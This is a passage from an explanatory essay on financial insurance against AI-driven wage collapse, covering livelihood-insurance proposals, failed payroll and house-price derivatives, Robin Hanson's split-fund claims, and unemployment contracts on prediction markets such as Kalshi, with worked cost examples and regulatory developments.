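Average pay in an occupation can rise because lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a law firm employs five junior paralegals on $50,000 and five senior ones on $90,000, an average of $70,000. If software replaces the juniors, the average pay of those still employed rises to $90,000, and a contract that pays out when the average falls pays nothing.

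Shiller's solution was to follow everyone who started in the occupation, including those who left it. If the five juniors earn nothing afterwards, the average for the original ten falls to $45,000. If they all find other work at $40,000, it falls only to $65,000. This average measures the damage better, because people who can easily change occupation have lost less. Abramowicz proposes that taxpayers state their occupation on tax returns, so that the government can publish what each year's group earns later. This would cost far less than a private survey, and sellers of the contracts could not tamper with the figures.

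Even this index would miss graduates who never get a first job, because they would not belong to any occupation's starting group. An index could instead divide total pay by the number of people aged 25 to 54, employed or not. But that index would also fall if more people chose to study or look after children. Abramowicz sees a similar problem with people who retire early or die, and suggests publishing several versions so that buyers and sellers can choose.

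An average can also hide a collapse in most people's wages. Suppose ten people earn $80,000 each, and AI then halves the pay of nine of them and raises the tenth's to $440,000. The average is still $80,000, but the median has halved, so an index of median pay would work much better for most workers.

A contract also has to settle on a fixed date, whereas statistical agencies go on revising their figures for years. The payroll options that banks began selling in 2002 used the first official estimate and ignored later revisions (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2007, *Macroeconomic Derivatives*). That works for a bet on one month's news, but over 32 years a change of definition could do more harm. Two of the earlier forecasts put today's American labour share at 55% and 60%. If an agency switched from a method that gave 60% to one that gave 55%, a labour-share contract on $80,000 would start paying about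 $6,700 a year even though nothing in the economy had changed. The contract would have to fix the method in advance or specify how to join the old series to the new one.

The contract does not need to mention AI. Shiller writes that livelihood insurance "would cover losses to livelihoods from all causes", and Abramowicz agrees that workers care more about losing income than about why they lost it. A policy limited to AI would be cheaper because it would not pay out in an ordinary recession, but someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused.

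California's efforts to track job losses from AI show how hard it would be to prove that AI was the cause. *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (Constantz, 2026) describes a tool that compares each occupation's estimated exposure to AI with monthly claims for unemployment benefits. If claims rise fastest in the most exposed occupations, AI may be responsible, but so may higher interest rates or a slump in the software industry. New York asks employers planning large layoffs whether AI was among the reasons. Either source can give a government early warning, but an employer's answer would be a poor basis for a payment of $40,000 a year. A long-lasting fall in pay is easier to verify, and requiring it to last several years would rule out most recessions. Alternatively, a contract could pay after a single drastic event. The economist Robin Hanson, for example,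 has proposed assets that pay only if robots take most jobs.

### What happened to similar markets

In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning options on the monthly change in the number of American payroll jobs outside farming. The simplest option paid $1 if the change was above a stated number. All the stakes went into one pool that the winners shared, as in horse-race betting, so a buyer did not need to find someone who wanted exactly the opposite bet.

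The first auctions were promising. According to Goldman Sachs' *Firms open new frontier in risk management* (2002), traders placed more than 120 orders worth over $60 million in the first two, which created options worth $19 million. The first auction also predicted the change in payrolls more accurately than economists did. Economists expected a rise of 7,000, auction prices implied a fall of 38,000, and payrolls fell by 43,000.

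The auctions moved to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) in September 2005, and CME (2006) added another payroll auction the following year. But the market stayed tiny. *Economic derivatives*, by Gadanecz, Moessner and Upper, puts the average payroll auction at about $9 million. Outstanding futures on ten-year US government bonds were worth, on average, 5,700 times as much as all the auctions on a month's payroll figure.

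Gadanecz and colleagues suggest that the options suited speculators better than hedgers. A fund manager who worries about how the payroll figure will affect her bonds may do better to hedge the bonds directly, because the effect also depends on interest rates and inflation. Without hedgers, a market lacks people who will accept a small average loss in return for protection. Workers might have filled that role, but these options expired within days. Gürkaynak and Wolfers conclude that the options could not provide the long-term protection Shiller had in mind.

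Later payroll contracts did worse. HedgeStreet, an exchange for small investors, stopped listing its yes-or-no payroll contracts in February 2007. CME Group (2008) announced payroll futures that customers could trade almost around the clock from that April. When the exchange withdrew them in December 2011, CME Group's *Delisting of Nonfarm Payroll Futures and Options Effective Monday, December 5, 2011* (2011) reported that none had ever traded. Exchanges now list contracts on the unemployment rate, but like the payroll contracts, these don't track wages.

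House prices are a better comparison, because a house, like a career, is a large asset that its owner cannot easily diversify. CME has listed futures on house prices in American cities since 2006, using indexes that Shiller helped to create. Abramowicz found that in January 2021 the exchange had one outstanding contract for New York and four for Los Angeles, out of about 86 million contracts of all kinds.

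A homeowner who bets against house prices has to find cash if prices rise, while her gain is tied up in the house. NBER's *Derivatives Markets for Home Prices* describes this as a possible obstacle to such markets, though Shiller doesn't think it is the main one. *A 30-Year Perspective on Property Derivatives* (Fabozzi, Shiller and Tunaru, 2020) reviews a range of others. A worker who only pays a premium for wage cover would not face sudden demands for cash, but she would if she sold claims on national income, as in Shiller's first proposal.

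MacroMarkets, a company that Shiller co-founded, tried to make such bets as easy as buying a share. Its "MacroShares" came in pairs, one for investors who expected a price or index to rise and one for those who expected it to fall. Each side's trust held US government securities and would use them to pay the other side. The first pair, on oil, opened in November 2006. Its shares traded at prices far from the value of the assets behind them, and the pair closed in 2008 because a rise in oil prices triggered an automatic termination, according to InvestmentNews' *MacroMarkets to pull the plug on MacroShares*. A second oil pair stopped trading in June 2009 after its deposits fell below $50 million.

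A pair of funds based on house prices in ten cities opened five days later, on June 30, 2009, and lasted six months. Exchange Traded Fund (ETF) Trading Strategies' *Two Housing Index ETFs Shut Down* (2009) gives the same reason for their closure: deposits below $50 million. The funds were also thinly traded. According to ETF Trends, both traded more than 10,000 shares on only three of the last 90 days. In The Reformed Broker's *Requiem for a Failed Product*, an investment adviser complained that the funds did not even hedge a homeowner's own house. A worker would face the same basis risk with a wage index.

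The government securities behind MacroShares made default unlikely, but only up to the amount deposited. To back the 35-year-old's contract this way, somebody would have to set aside about $816,000 for her alone. When the first oil pair ended, investors who had bet on rising oil prices collected their gains but lost their protection against further rises just when prices were moving fastest. A wage contract with a similar clause could end halfway through a collapse.

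Timing may have mattered in some of these failures. Athanasoulis and colleagues note that economists proposed futures on American consumer prices in the 1970s, when inflation was high. The contracts didn't open until 1985, after inflation had come down, and had almost stopped trading by 1986. A similar market in Brazil, where inflation was much less predictable, flourished until the government closed it. Workers have more reason to worry about their future wages now than they did in 2003, so a wage contract might find more buyers today. But this is a guess, and the house-price shares failed even though they opened in the aftermath of a housing crash.

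### Why nobody sells livelihood insurance

Abramowicz blames both buyers and sellers. Most people buy insurance because a law or a lender requires it, or because their employer offers it. Livelihood insurance is harder to understand than fire insurance, since it pays when other people lose income. In most years it would pay nothing, so buyers might regret the expense. They may also expect the government to rescue them in a crisis. Athanasoulis and colleagues add that people tend to attribute changes in their income to their own effort or luck, and so underestimate how much they depend on the wider economy.

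The first company to sell wage contracts would have to pay for advertising that explains all this to the public. Rivals could then copy the product and undercut its price, because one company's wage contract is much like another's. Abramowicz thinks this discourages anyone from going first. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why house-price futures, which already existed, still attracted almost nobody.

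Sellers also have no past prices to guide them. Shiller estimated in *Aggregate Income Risks and Hedging Mechanisms* that returns on claims to national income would vary about as much as returns on shares, so sellers will probably want a high price for taking on the risk.

The sellers of such a contract would also need enough money to pay the claims. Abramowicz notes that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital, while the pandemic cost roughly $6 trillion, or about 4.3% of a world output of $142 trillion. He replies that hedge funds and other investors could supply more, and that policies on relative pay would never all fall due at once. The second reply doesn't help with a general wage collapse, because those policies would not pay out in one. He suggests that workers could buy separate cover against a national decline, but that cover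 would need enormous reserves, or sellers who expected to gain from AI.

Some objections go beyond the difficulty of starting a market. The review in Knowledge at Wharton points out that voluntary cover helps only people with the foresight to buy it, so it would do little to stop inequality from growing. It also expresses doubt that people or countries would honour long contracts that cost more than they expected. Hockett (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *Real Arrow-Securities for All* that hedges on wages and house prices would make the economy fairer as well as more efficient, and that people betting on disasters could serve as the insurers if they had to keep deposits to cover their losses.

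Abramowicz proposes that the government start by publishing the indexes. It could then run an exchange where investors sell workers claims that pay out if income in the workers' occupation falls. He also considers making cover compulsory. One version would pay half of any fall beyond 20% in an occupation's relative pay, so the 35-year-old would get $12,000 a year if her occupation's relative pay halved. People who didn't want cover would look for the policy most likely to return their money and least useful in a disaster, so the government would have to regulate the choice of policies closely. He also considers a mandate politically unrealistic.

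He prefers a temporary subsidy. For example, a worker who bought $1 of cover from a private seller could buy another $10 from the government at 25% below the private price. Private sellers would still have to judge the risk, because their own money would be at stake, and the government would withdraw the discount as the market grew or if people showed no interest. This could work well for a decline in one occupation. But if the same offer applied to cover on the national wage, a collapse would leave the government owing ten times as much as the private sellers while it was collecting far less tax on wages.

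## How would an asset that pays only if machines take most jobs work?

A contract on a wage index protects workers only if its seller can pay, and in a general collapse the seller would owe money to almost every worker at once. To avoid this problem, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed that investors put up the money in advance. Workers would buy claims on it that pay only if machines suddenly take most jobs.

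When Hanson first wrote about betting markets, in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he suggested that scientists bet on disputed questions and that anyone could use the same markets "to insure against technological risk". One of his examples was a company trying to develop cold fusion, a supposed energy source that scientists were then arguing about. By also betting against cold fusion, the founders would collect money if it turned out not to exist, so they would be gambling only on their own ability to develop it. A worker who fears AI needs the opposite bet, one that the technology will succeed, because she loses if it does.

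### Splitting a fund in two

The plan first defines the event precisely. Hanson's example is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, completed by a fixed date. Both thresholds are far below the current US rate of about 62%. Nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the fall.

A trustee then buys shares in a fund that owns a broad mix of global stocks, bonds and property. Suppose a share costs $100 and the deadline is the end of 2040. For each share, the trustee issues two claims. The worker's claim becomes the share if the event happens by then, and the investor's claim becomes the share if it doesn't.

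Whatever happens, the trustee owes one share to one person and already holds that share, so it can't run short, however many workers buy cover and however likely the event becomes. An insurer, by contrast, promises to find the money after the loss. Workers would still depend on the trustee to keep the shares safe, on somebody to judge honestly whether the event had happened, and on the shares being worth something afterwards.

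The prices of the two claims are tied together:

worker's claim + investor's claim = price of a whole share

If the two claims sold for $104 in total, anyone could buy a share for $100, have the trustee split it, and sell the two claims for a $4 profit. If they sold for $96, traders would buy both and exchange them for a share. Either trade would push the total back towards $100.

Suppose the worker's claim sells for $5 and the investor's for $95. If the event happens, the worker receives a share, which she can sell to pay her living expenses, and the investor loses the $95. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2040, the worker loses her $5 and the investor gets the $100 share for $95, with the $5 discount as the reward for taking the risk.

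The same technique already works with cash. According to *How Positions Work* by Polymarket, a prediction market, users can turn a dollar of collateral into a YES token and a NO token. The dollar stays locked up until someone returns both tokens or the market settles. At settlement, the winning token is worth $1 and the other is worth nothing. Hanson would split a fund instead of cash, choosing assets that should keep much of their value whether or not the event happens. The fund would also earn a return before settlement.

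As 2040 approached, workers would sell their claims and buy ones with a later date. But if everyone in 2038 expected machines to take most jobs in the mid-2040s, a claim dated 2040 would be nearly worthless, while one dated 2050 would be very expensive. The 35-year-old could avoid this problem by buying a claim that runs until 2058, when she turns 67. It would cost more because it covers more years, and the investor on the other side might have to wait 32 years to learn the outcome.

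### What $300 a year would buy

Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk at about $300 a year. That is right for one year's pay, because 1% of $30,000 is $300. But if machines have taken most jobs, the worker will probably need an income for much longer than a year. To replace her wage for ever, the payout has to be large enough for her to live on the return it earns. The fair yearly cost is then

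yearly cost = h × W ÷ r

where h is the yearly risk, W is the wage and r is the return after inflation. The table uses a 1% risk and a 4% return, and leaves out fees and the seller's profit.

| Pay replaced | Payout needed | Cost per year | Share of a $30,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $30,000 | $300 | 1% |
| 20 years | About $408,000 | About $4,100 | 14% |
| For ever | $750,000 | $7,500 | 25% |

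Few people earning $30,000 a year could spare $4,100 of it. Hanson suggests that workers buy their claims gradually, which would make the cost easier to bear but leave them with little cover in the early years. He also argues that the plan makes sense at almost any odds, since a less likely event is cheaper to insure against. The price does fall as the risk falls, but $300 a year would buy 20 years' pay only if the risk were about 0.07% a year.

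The 35-year-old earning $80,000 needs $800,000 of cover, which would cost $8,000 a year at a 1% risk. If she instead bought all her cover at once, at $5 a claim, she would need 8,000 claims. These would cost $40,000, or two-fifths of her savings.

If she instead spent the $40,000 on 400 whole shares, and they were still worth $100 each after a collapse, she would have $40,000 rather than $800,000. But she would also keep her $40,000 if no collapse came, whereas the claims would expire worthless. Splitting the fund lets her avoid paying for a payout in the outcome where she still has her salary.

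### Reading the price as a probability

Hanson hopes the claims would also serve as a public warning. He proposes dividing the price of the worker's claim by the price of a whole share to estimate the chance of the event. Claims with different dates would show when traders expected it. The division gives the right chance in the example so far, because $5 divided by $100 is 5%.

It works only because the example assumed that a share would be worth the same either way. If automation made companies far more profitable, a share might be worth $500 after the event and $100 without it. At a 5% chance, and ignoring interest, the worker's claim is now worth 5% of $500, or $25. The investor's claim is still worth $95, so a whole share costs $120, and the ratio is 21%. Anyone who read that as a probability would think the event four times as likely as it was. In general,

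price ratio = p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

where p is the chance of the event, and k is the value of the fund if it happens divided by its value if it doesn't. The error can also go the other way. If the event halved the value of the fund, the ratio would be only 2.6%, and the public would be too calm.

Splitting dollars as well as shares would solve this problem. Hanson (1996) described an earlier version in *Policy Markets*, with assets that were each worth $1 in one combination of circumstances, such as a Clinton victory followed by a war. If a claim on $1 costs five cents, traders put the chance of the event at about 5%, and the size of the fund doesn't distort that estimate. Workers could also compare the two kinds of claim to estimate a share's value after the event. If a claim on a share costs $25 and a claim on a dollar costs five cents, traders expect the share to be worth $500. The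 35-year-old would then need 1,600 claims instead of 8,000. They would still cost $40,000, because each is five times as expensive. If the traders were wrong and a share was worth only $100, she would receive $160,000.

The price of a claim that pays a dollar if machines take most jobs can differ from the probability that they will, because people may pay extra for money that arrives when they most need it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that a similar motive already raises the price of AI shares.

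Workers' purchases could make the prices more informative. In the Cato Institute interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson divides traders into wolves, who know something, and sheep, who trade for other reasons. Wolves make money from sheep, so a market with more sheep attracts more wolves, and its prices become more accurate. Workers buying protection would be sheep, losing a little on average to better-informed traders.

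### Collapses that would not trigger a payment

Hanson's example covers only a very large, very fast change. The table shows the outcomes of several paths that start from today's 62%.

| What happens | Time from 35% to 10% | Does the claim pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation falls by 10 points a year | 2.5 years | Yes, after just over five years |
| Participation falls by 2 points a year | 12.5 years | No |
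| Participation falls evenly to 10% over 40 years | 19 years | No |
| Participation falls to 45.5% by 2050 | It never reaches 35% | No |
| Pay halves, but people keep working | It never reaches 35% | No |

The 40-year path resembles earlier economic transformations. According to Bank Underground (2016), a blog by Bank of England staff, the industrial revolution took at least 50 years and the wave of new technology around 1900 took about 40. AI may well spread faster than steam engines did, but even at several times the speed it could miss a ten-year limit if machines were slow to take the last jobs. The 45.5% path is the low end of the economists' range in Karger and colleagues' survey, so Hanson's event is far outside what most of them expected, even from rapid AI progress.

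Participation is also an awkward measure because it includes people who are looking for work. If half of all workers lost their jobs and kept searching, participation would not change. Governments often require people on unemployment benefits to look for a job, so a generous benefit could delay the asset's payout. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would avoid this problem.

In *AI #5* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticized the plan partly because it needs a "robust definition". Hanson answers that statisticians have long measured participation well and should still be able to during a disruption. That is probably true, but the insurance would do little for workers whose pay disappeared while participation stayed high. A better design might release part of the cover when employment falls to 50% of adults, and more at 40% and 30%, however long the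 fall takes. It would cost more because it would pay in more circumstances.

Many people would also lose their jobs years before any national trigger. Hanson suggests they sell their claims early, since the price should rise as the event becomes more likely. Suppose the 35-year-old holds 1,600 claims that she bought for $25 each. If she is laid off when traders put the chance of the event at 20% and still expect a share to be worth $500 afterwards, each claim is worth $100. She can sell them all for $160,000, or two years' salary. If she is laid off while traders still put the chance at 5%, she gets back only the $40,000 she paid. Selling early would therefore help her most if her occupation was automated shortly before the others, and in either case she would give up her protection against the event itself.

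### What a payout would not protect

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the plan can only protect a person's own finances, and only with a single payment. If mass unemployment causes social order to break down, people with money will suffer too. He adds that the plan does little about the danger that AI kills everyone, which is true of any financial asset.

Hanson replies that society will deteriorate less if more people are insured. This is a good reply if the trouble comes from poverty, since people who can pay their rent have less reason to riot. But the reply depends on most people being insured. One worker who buys claims makes no noticeable difference to social order, so she has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding how much to buy. Workers left to themselves would probably buy too little.

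The reply also doesn't address what people lose besides income. *You don't want luxury unemployment* (2026) points out that unemployment lowers life satisfaction more than divorce does, and three times as much as bad health. Those figures describe unemployed people in a society where most others have jobs, so the effect could be smaller if hardly anyone worked. Some of it would surely remain even with a larger payout.

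### Why almost nobody has pursued it

Hanson has long considered this the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI. He says he knows many people who are very worried about AI but has not persuaded any of them to work on the idea.

The law is one obstacle, because the claims are derivatives, whose value depends on another asset, and Hanson acknowledges that American rules do not allow anyone to sell them to ordinary workers. He thinks changing those rules may take most of the effort. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson describes the history of financial regulation as a general ban on gambling, with exceptions for purposes that lawmakers gradually came to accept. For example, the United States banned futures markets as gambling in the late nineteenth century. Lawmakers now accept insurance against shared risks as one of those purposes, so workers' claims seem a good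 candidate for another exception.

The rules for simpler contracts have already loosened. Hanson says in his interview with the Cato Institute that legal changes have let the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket offer bets on many more subjects. He also says that some cryptocurrency firms now make major decisions with conditional markets, which show what traders think the firm would be worth if it did or didn't adopt a proposal. This suggests that the mechanics of splitting assets are no longer a serious obstacle. The ban on sales to the public also doesn't explain why institutions and rich people, who can trade many more kinds of derivatives, haven't set up a market for this asset among themselves.

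Many people don't expect machines to take most jobs. Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen, for example, told a conference that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", though he expects it to change most jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026). The plan needs such people, because they should be happy to buy the investor's claims at a discount. But it also needs enough worried workers to buy the other side. If everyone thought the risk was 0.01% a year, 20 years' cover on a $30,000 wage would have a fair price of only $41 a year, and fees could easily exceed that.

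People who do expect machines to take most jobs may have other reasons not to buy the asset. Some think goods will then be so cheap that nobody will need insurance. Manufactured goods could become that cheap, but land would still be scarce, and someone with no income or assets would depend on other people's generosity. Others expect AI to kill them, so they would have no use for a payout.

Rivals could copy these claims once someone launched them, a problem Abramowicz also saw for livelihood insurance. In the interview, Hanson says that new institutions in general are adopted slowly because the world gains much more from an innovation than the innovator does. He also believes that people's demand for hedging is much smaller than their potential demand for better decisions. If so, a market that depends on millions of workers wanting a hedge will be especially hard to start.

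He suggests that technology companies could start by buying claims for their own employees, to show that their concern about AI is sincere. This would create the first steady demand, and the companies could easily afford it. But many of those employees need the cover less than a bookkeeper does, because they already own shares in the companies building AI.

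## Do prediction markets already sell this cover?

Nobody yet sells Hanson's claims on a split fund, but Americans can buy event contracts, which split a dollar in the same way as Polymarket's tokens. For one trader to pay 30 cents for "Yes", which pays $1 if the event happens, another must pay 70 cents for "No", and the exchange holds the dollar until the result is known. This removes most of the counterparty risk, the risk that whoever owes the payout cannot or does not pay.

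For someone who wants protection, the price of Yes is the cost of each dollar of cover. At 30 cents, $80,000 of cover costs $24,000. Some of the payout is the buyer's own money coming back, so

net gain if the event happens = payout × (1 − price)

which here is $56,000. The distinction hardly matters for fire insurance, where the premium is tiny compared with the payout. It matters a lot for contracts on the labour market, because many of them cost 50 cents or more.

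### What the exchanges list

Kalshi's *Employment* (2026), a page on the prediction market's website, listed 21 groups of contracts in early March 2026. Most were about a single month's unemployment rate, in countries including Mexico and Japan, and none was about wages. Interactive Brokers, an online broker, sells similar contracts from its affiliate ForecastEx, and by June it also offered contracts from Kalshi and CME.

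Small differences in wording can decide who gets paid. Torres (2026), in *Thursday Claims with ForecastEx and Kalshi*, notes that ForecastEx's contracts on weekly unemployment claims pay if the figure is "above" a threshold, while Kalshi's pay if it is "at least" the threshold. If claims were exactly 220,000, a Kalshi contract with that threshold would pay $1 and a ForecastEx contract with the same threshold would pay nothing.

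Most of these markets are very small. By early March, traders had traded $392,404 of contracts on how high US unemployment would get in 2026, $6,408 on the US rate for March and $574 on Germany's. These figures overstate the cover in force, because trading volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it.

The busiest contract was on whether there would be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. Kalshi showed a volume of $937,174 in early March. Five weeks later, *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* (Chepkova, 2026) reported more than $30 million and quoted a Kalshi executive saying the market was growing by 20% a week. At that rate, the market would have grown only about 2.5-fold in five weeks, so either trading surged or the two figures measure different things.

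Few contracts settle more than a year ahead. Kalshi offers some on how high US unemployment will go before 2030, and one that runs to 2031 on whether American output per hour will grow by more than 2% a year. The productivity contract cost about 60 cents in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026). Like a trill, it would pay whether the gains went to workers or owners. The 35-year-old will be about 40 when it settles and will still have 27 years of work to protect.

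### Paying 94.5 cents for a dollar

The tech-layoffs contract pays if employers in the information sector lay off more than 447,000 people in 2026, the 2025 total. The sector includes publishers, film studios and telephone companies as well as software firms. A Yes cost about 70 cents in early March and 83 cents in April. Robinhood, another broker that sells the contract, later listed a Yes at 94.5 cents on its page *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025*, apparently in early autumn.

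At that price, $80,000 of cover costs $75,600. The buyer would gain $4,400 if layoffs passed the threshold, and lose the whole $75,600 if they didn't. Robinhood also charges fees, which at 2 cents a contract, for example, would take $1,600 of the gain. The contract was still useful as a forecast, but it was nearly useless as insurance because traders already thought layoffs were very likely to pass the threshold.

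Waiting for next year's contract might not help. If it also compared layoffs with the previous year's, the threshold would be 2026's total. Layoffs could then stay very high for years without triggering another payment.

### Paying 9 cents for a dollar

Cover is much cheaper when few people expect to need it. In late December 2025, with US unemployment at 4.6%, ForecastEx listed one contract on whether the rate would be above 4.7% in December 2026 and another on whether it would be above 5.2%. Torres (2025), in *Hedging Recession Risk, Job Losses*, gave their prices as 9 cents and 2 cents and recommended them as a hedge against a recession. The 35-year-old could have covered $80,000 for $7,200 with the first or $1,600 with the second. The quoted prices were the highest bids, so buying immediately probably cost more.

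Torres thought both contracts were far too cheap. Traders on the same platform put the chance of a recession by the end of 2026 at 41%, and unemployment has always risen in recessions. The prices did look inconsistent, but the recession contract could just as easily have been the mispriced one. By May 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance of a recession that year at 16%. In November it was almost zero, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026).

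Unemployment fell too, to 4.3% by the middle of the year and 4.0% in November. The December figure comes out in January 2027, and even the 4.7% contract would pay only if unemployment rose by 0.8 percentage points in one month. Buyers of either contract will almost certainly lose their money. That loss alone doesn't make the contracts a bad purchase, since insurance against fire can be worth buying even in a year without one.

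### One year's salary, covered until 2030

A worker worried about AI needs a longer contract and a higher threshold. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reported Kalshi's prices in May 2026: 75 cents for unemployment above 7% before 2030, 60 cents for above 8% and 47 cents for above 9%. Octagon AI, which publishes research on prediction markets, gave slightly later prices of 52 cents for above 9% and 35 cents for above 10%.

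The table shows what the 35-year-old would have paid to receive one year's salary, before fees.

| Event | Date of price | Price | Cost of $80,000 of cover | Net gain if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sector layoffs above 447,000 in 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 94.5¢ | $75,600 | $4,400 |
| Unemployment above 4.7% in December 2026 | December 2025 | 9¢ | $7,200 | $72,800 |
| Unemployment above 5.2% in December 2026 | December 2025 | 2¢ | $1,600 | $78,400 |
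| Unemployment above 6% at any time in 2026 | March 2026 | 23¢ | $18,400 | $61,600 |
| Unemployment above 8% before 2030 | May 2026 | 60¢ | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Unemployment above 9% before 2030 | May 2026 | 52¢ | $41,600 | $38,400 |
| Unemployment above 10% before 2030 | May 2026 | 35¢ | $28,000 | $52,000 |

Covering one year's pay against unemployment above 9% would cost $41,600 of her $100,000 savings. If unemployment did rise above 9%, her net gain would be less than half a year's salary. Covering the full $800,000 would cost $416,000, which she doesn't have.

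Whether this price is fair depends on how likely the event is. Workers in Hendren's study would pay a mark-up of up to about 60% for ordinary unemployment cover. At that mark-up, 52 cents is worth paying only if she thinks the chance is at least a third, though she might accept a higher mark-up against something as bad as a collapse. Unemployment has passed 9% only a few times since the Second World War. Octagon AI's own model gives a 53.5% chance, partly because the Federal Reserve's stress tests include 10% unemployment. But stress tests use hypothetical disasters to check whether banks would survive, so they are poor evidence of what will happen. Octagon AI also notes that mainstream forecasts have unemployment peaking below 5%.

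Some of the price may be compensation for waiting. Someone who bought No at 48 cents in late May 2026 might not receive the $1 payout until 2030. If the exchange paid no interest and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the No buyer would need about a 55% chance of winning to break even. A Yes price of 52 cents would then be consistent with a 45% chance of high unemployment, which is still very high. The 35-year-old would also give up about $6,300 of interest on her $41,600. Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which would reduce both costs, but the payout is fixed in dollars, so inflation would still reduce its value.

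She might also struggle to find enough sellers. Her $41,600 is more than a tenth of all the money traded by early March on how high US unemployment would get in 2026, and an order that size could push up the price. Exchanges can also limit how much one person holds. A limit of $25,000, for example, would stop her at about 48,000 contracts.

A million workers, well under 1% of the American labour force, could not all do this today. They would have to put up $41.6 billion, and the buyers of No contracts would have to put up another $38.4 billion. Trading on all federally registered prediction markets came to a little over $25 billion in 2025.

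### The wrong event, and the wrong buyer

Unemployment is a poor proxy for this worker's income. If pay in her occupation halved while other people kept their jobs, she would receive nothing. She would also receive nothing if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. In November 2026, for example, unemployment fell because the workforce shrank. But she would receive the full payout if a pandemic pushed unemployment above 9% for one month, even if she never missed a day's work.

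The short horizon adds to the basis risk. If unemployment reached 8% in 2029 and 15% in 2032, cover that pays out only if unemployment reaches 9% before 2030 would expire worthless. As with Hanson's dated claims, replacing it in 2029 would probably be very expensive.

Insider trading also gives sellers a reason to charge more. The buyer of No has to worry that the buyer of Yes knows about a company's unannounced layoffs, which is the adverse selection problem again. There should be less inside information about national unemployment, although government statisticians see the figures early and staff at AI companies see unreleased models.

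Robinhood bars trading by employees of the agencies that supply the data and by anyone with important non-public information, according to its page. In June 2026, Kalshi announced that users would have to verify their employer before trading in certain markets. Washenko (2026), in *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, describes this as a precaution against insider trading. A federal rule will also require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

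These rules make the market fairer, but they could exclude people with the most reason to hedge. A software engineer who has heard that her large employer is planning layoffs may have to stay out of the tech-layoffs contract.

### Hedging or gambling?

In June, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges, proposed a rule titled *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The rule argues that event contracts let people hedge against events that no traditional instrument covers, including economic ones, and that their prices are informative. These prices do seem informative over short periods. In early July, traders at Interactive Brokers put even odds on June payrolls rising by more than about 111,700, while economists expected 110,000.

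Kalshi's favourite examples are small businesses. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) reproduces a marketing email about a man who runs a property business near a Montana ski resort. He loses bookings when the season starts late, so he bought "No" on the resort opening before November 22. If it opens late, the contract offsets some of his loss.

Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* says sports contracts reportedly account for more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, cites a CFTC figure of about $6 billion in sports contracts in December 2025 alone. That is about 15,000 times what Kalshi's customers had traded by March on how high American unemployment would go that year. State officials argue that much of the sports trading is effectively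 sports betting.

*Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an AI tool that suggests Kalshi contracts to business owners. The tool's creator wrote a year earlier that "if you strip away the branding, prediction markets are a game", though he says he has moved on from that essay. Kalshi argues that, unlike a casino, it doesn't profit from its customers' losses. But the law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) that the company sometimes takes part in the trades itself.

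The same contract can be a hedge for one person and a gamble for another. A worker who buys cover against high unemployment reduces her risk, while a trader with no income at stake adds to his by taking the other side, which someone must do for her to get cover. Contracts on unemployment are much more plausible as hedges than contracts on football, because high unemployment costs many people money.

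Federal law is now fairly favourable to prediction markets. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule with a two-step test for contracts (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). The agency first asks whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct. If it does, the agency compares benefits, such as hedging, with the risks of manipulation and inside information, and can ban the contract. A contract on unemployment or layoffs involves none of these activities, so it should pass at the first step. A day earlier, the CFTC had proposed limits on how exchanges market to the public, including restrictions on "risk-free" bonuses and credit card payments.

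Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law. The courts disagree about sports contracts. One federal appeals court has sided with Kalshi, but CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports that another ruled for Nevada, and in September a third held that Ohio and Tennessee could enforce their gambling laws against the company. In late October, the CFTC sued Utah to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws, and the next day Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck expects that the Supreme Court will have to settle the question.

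A defeat over sports would not make unemployment contracts illegal. But Kalshi does most of its business in sports, and without that income it might have less reason to keep running markets in which a few thousand dollars change hands.

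## Do shares rise when wages fall?

Unlike event contracts, company shares have no expiry date, and millions of workers could buy them without overwhelming the market. Shares are also claims on profits, which might grow if machines replaced people. In the simple economy described earlier, owners gain more than workers lose, so a worker who already owned enough shares would gain overall.

Shares are a hedge against a wage collapse only if they would be worth more after a collapse than without one. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $150 in ten years if wages hold up. If it would be worth $400 after a wage collapse, it is a hedge. If it would be worth $150 either way, it is ordinary saving, and if it would be worth $60 after a collapse, it makes the worker's position worse. For the share to reach $400, profits would have to rise as pay fell, and they would have to go to companies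 whose shares the worker could have bought beforehand.

### Do wages follow profits?

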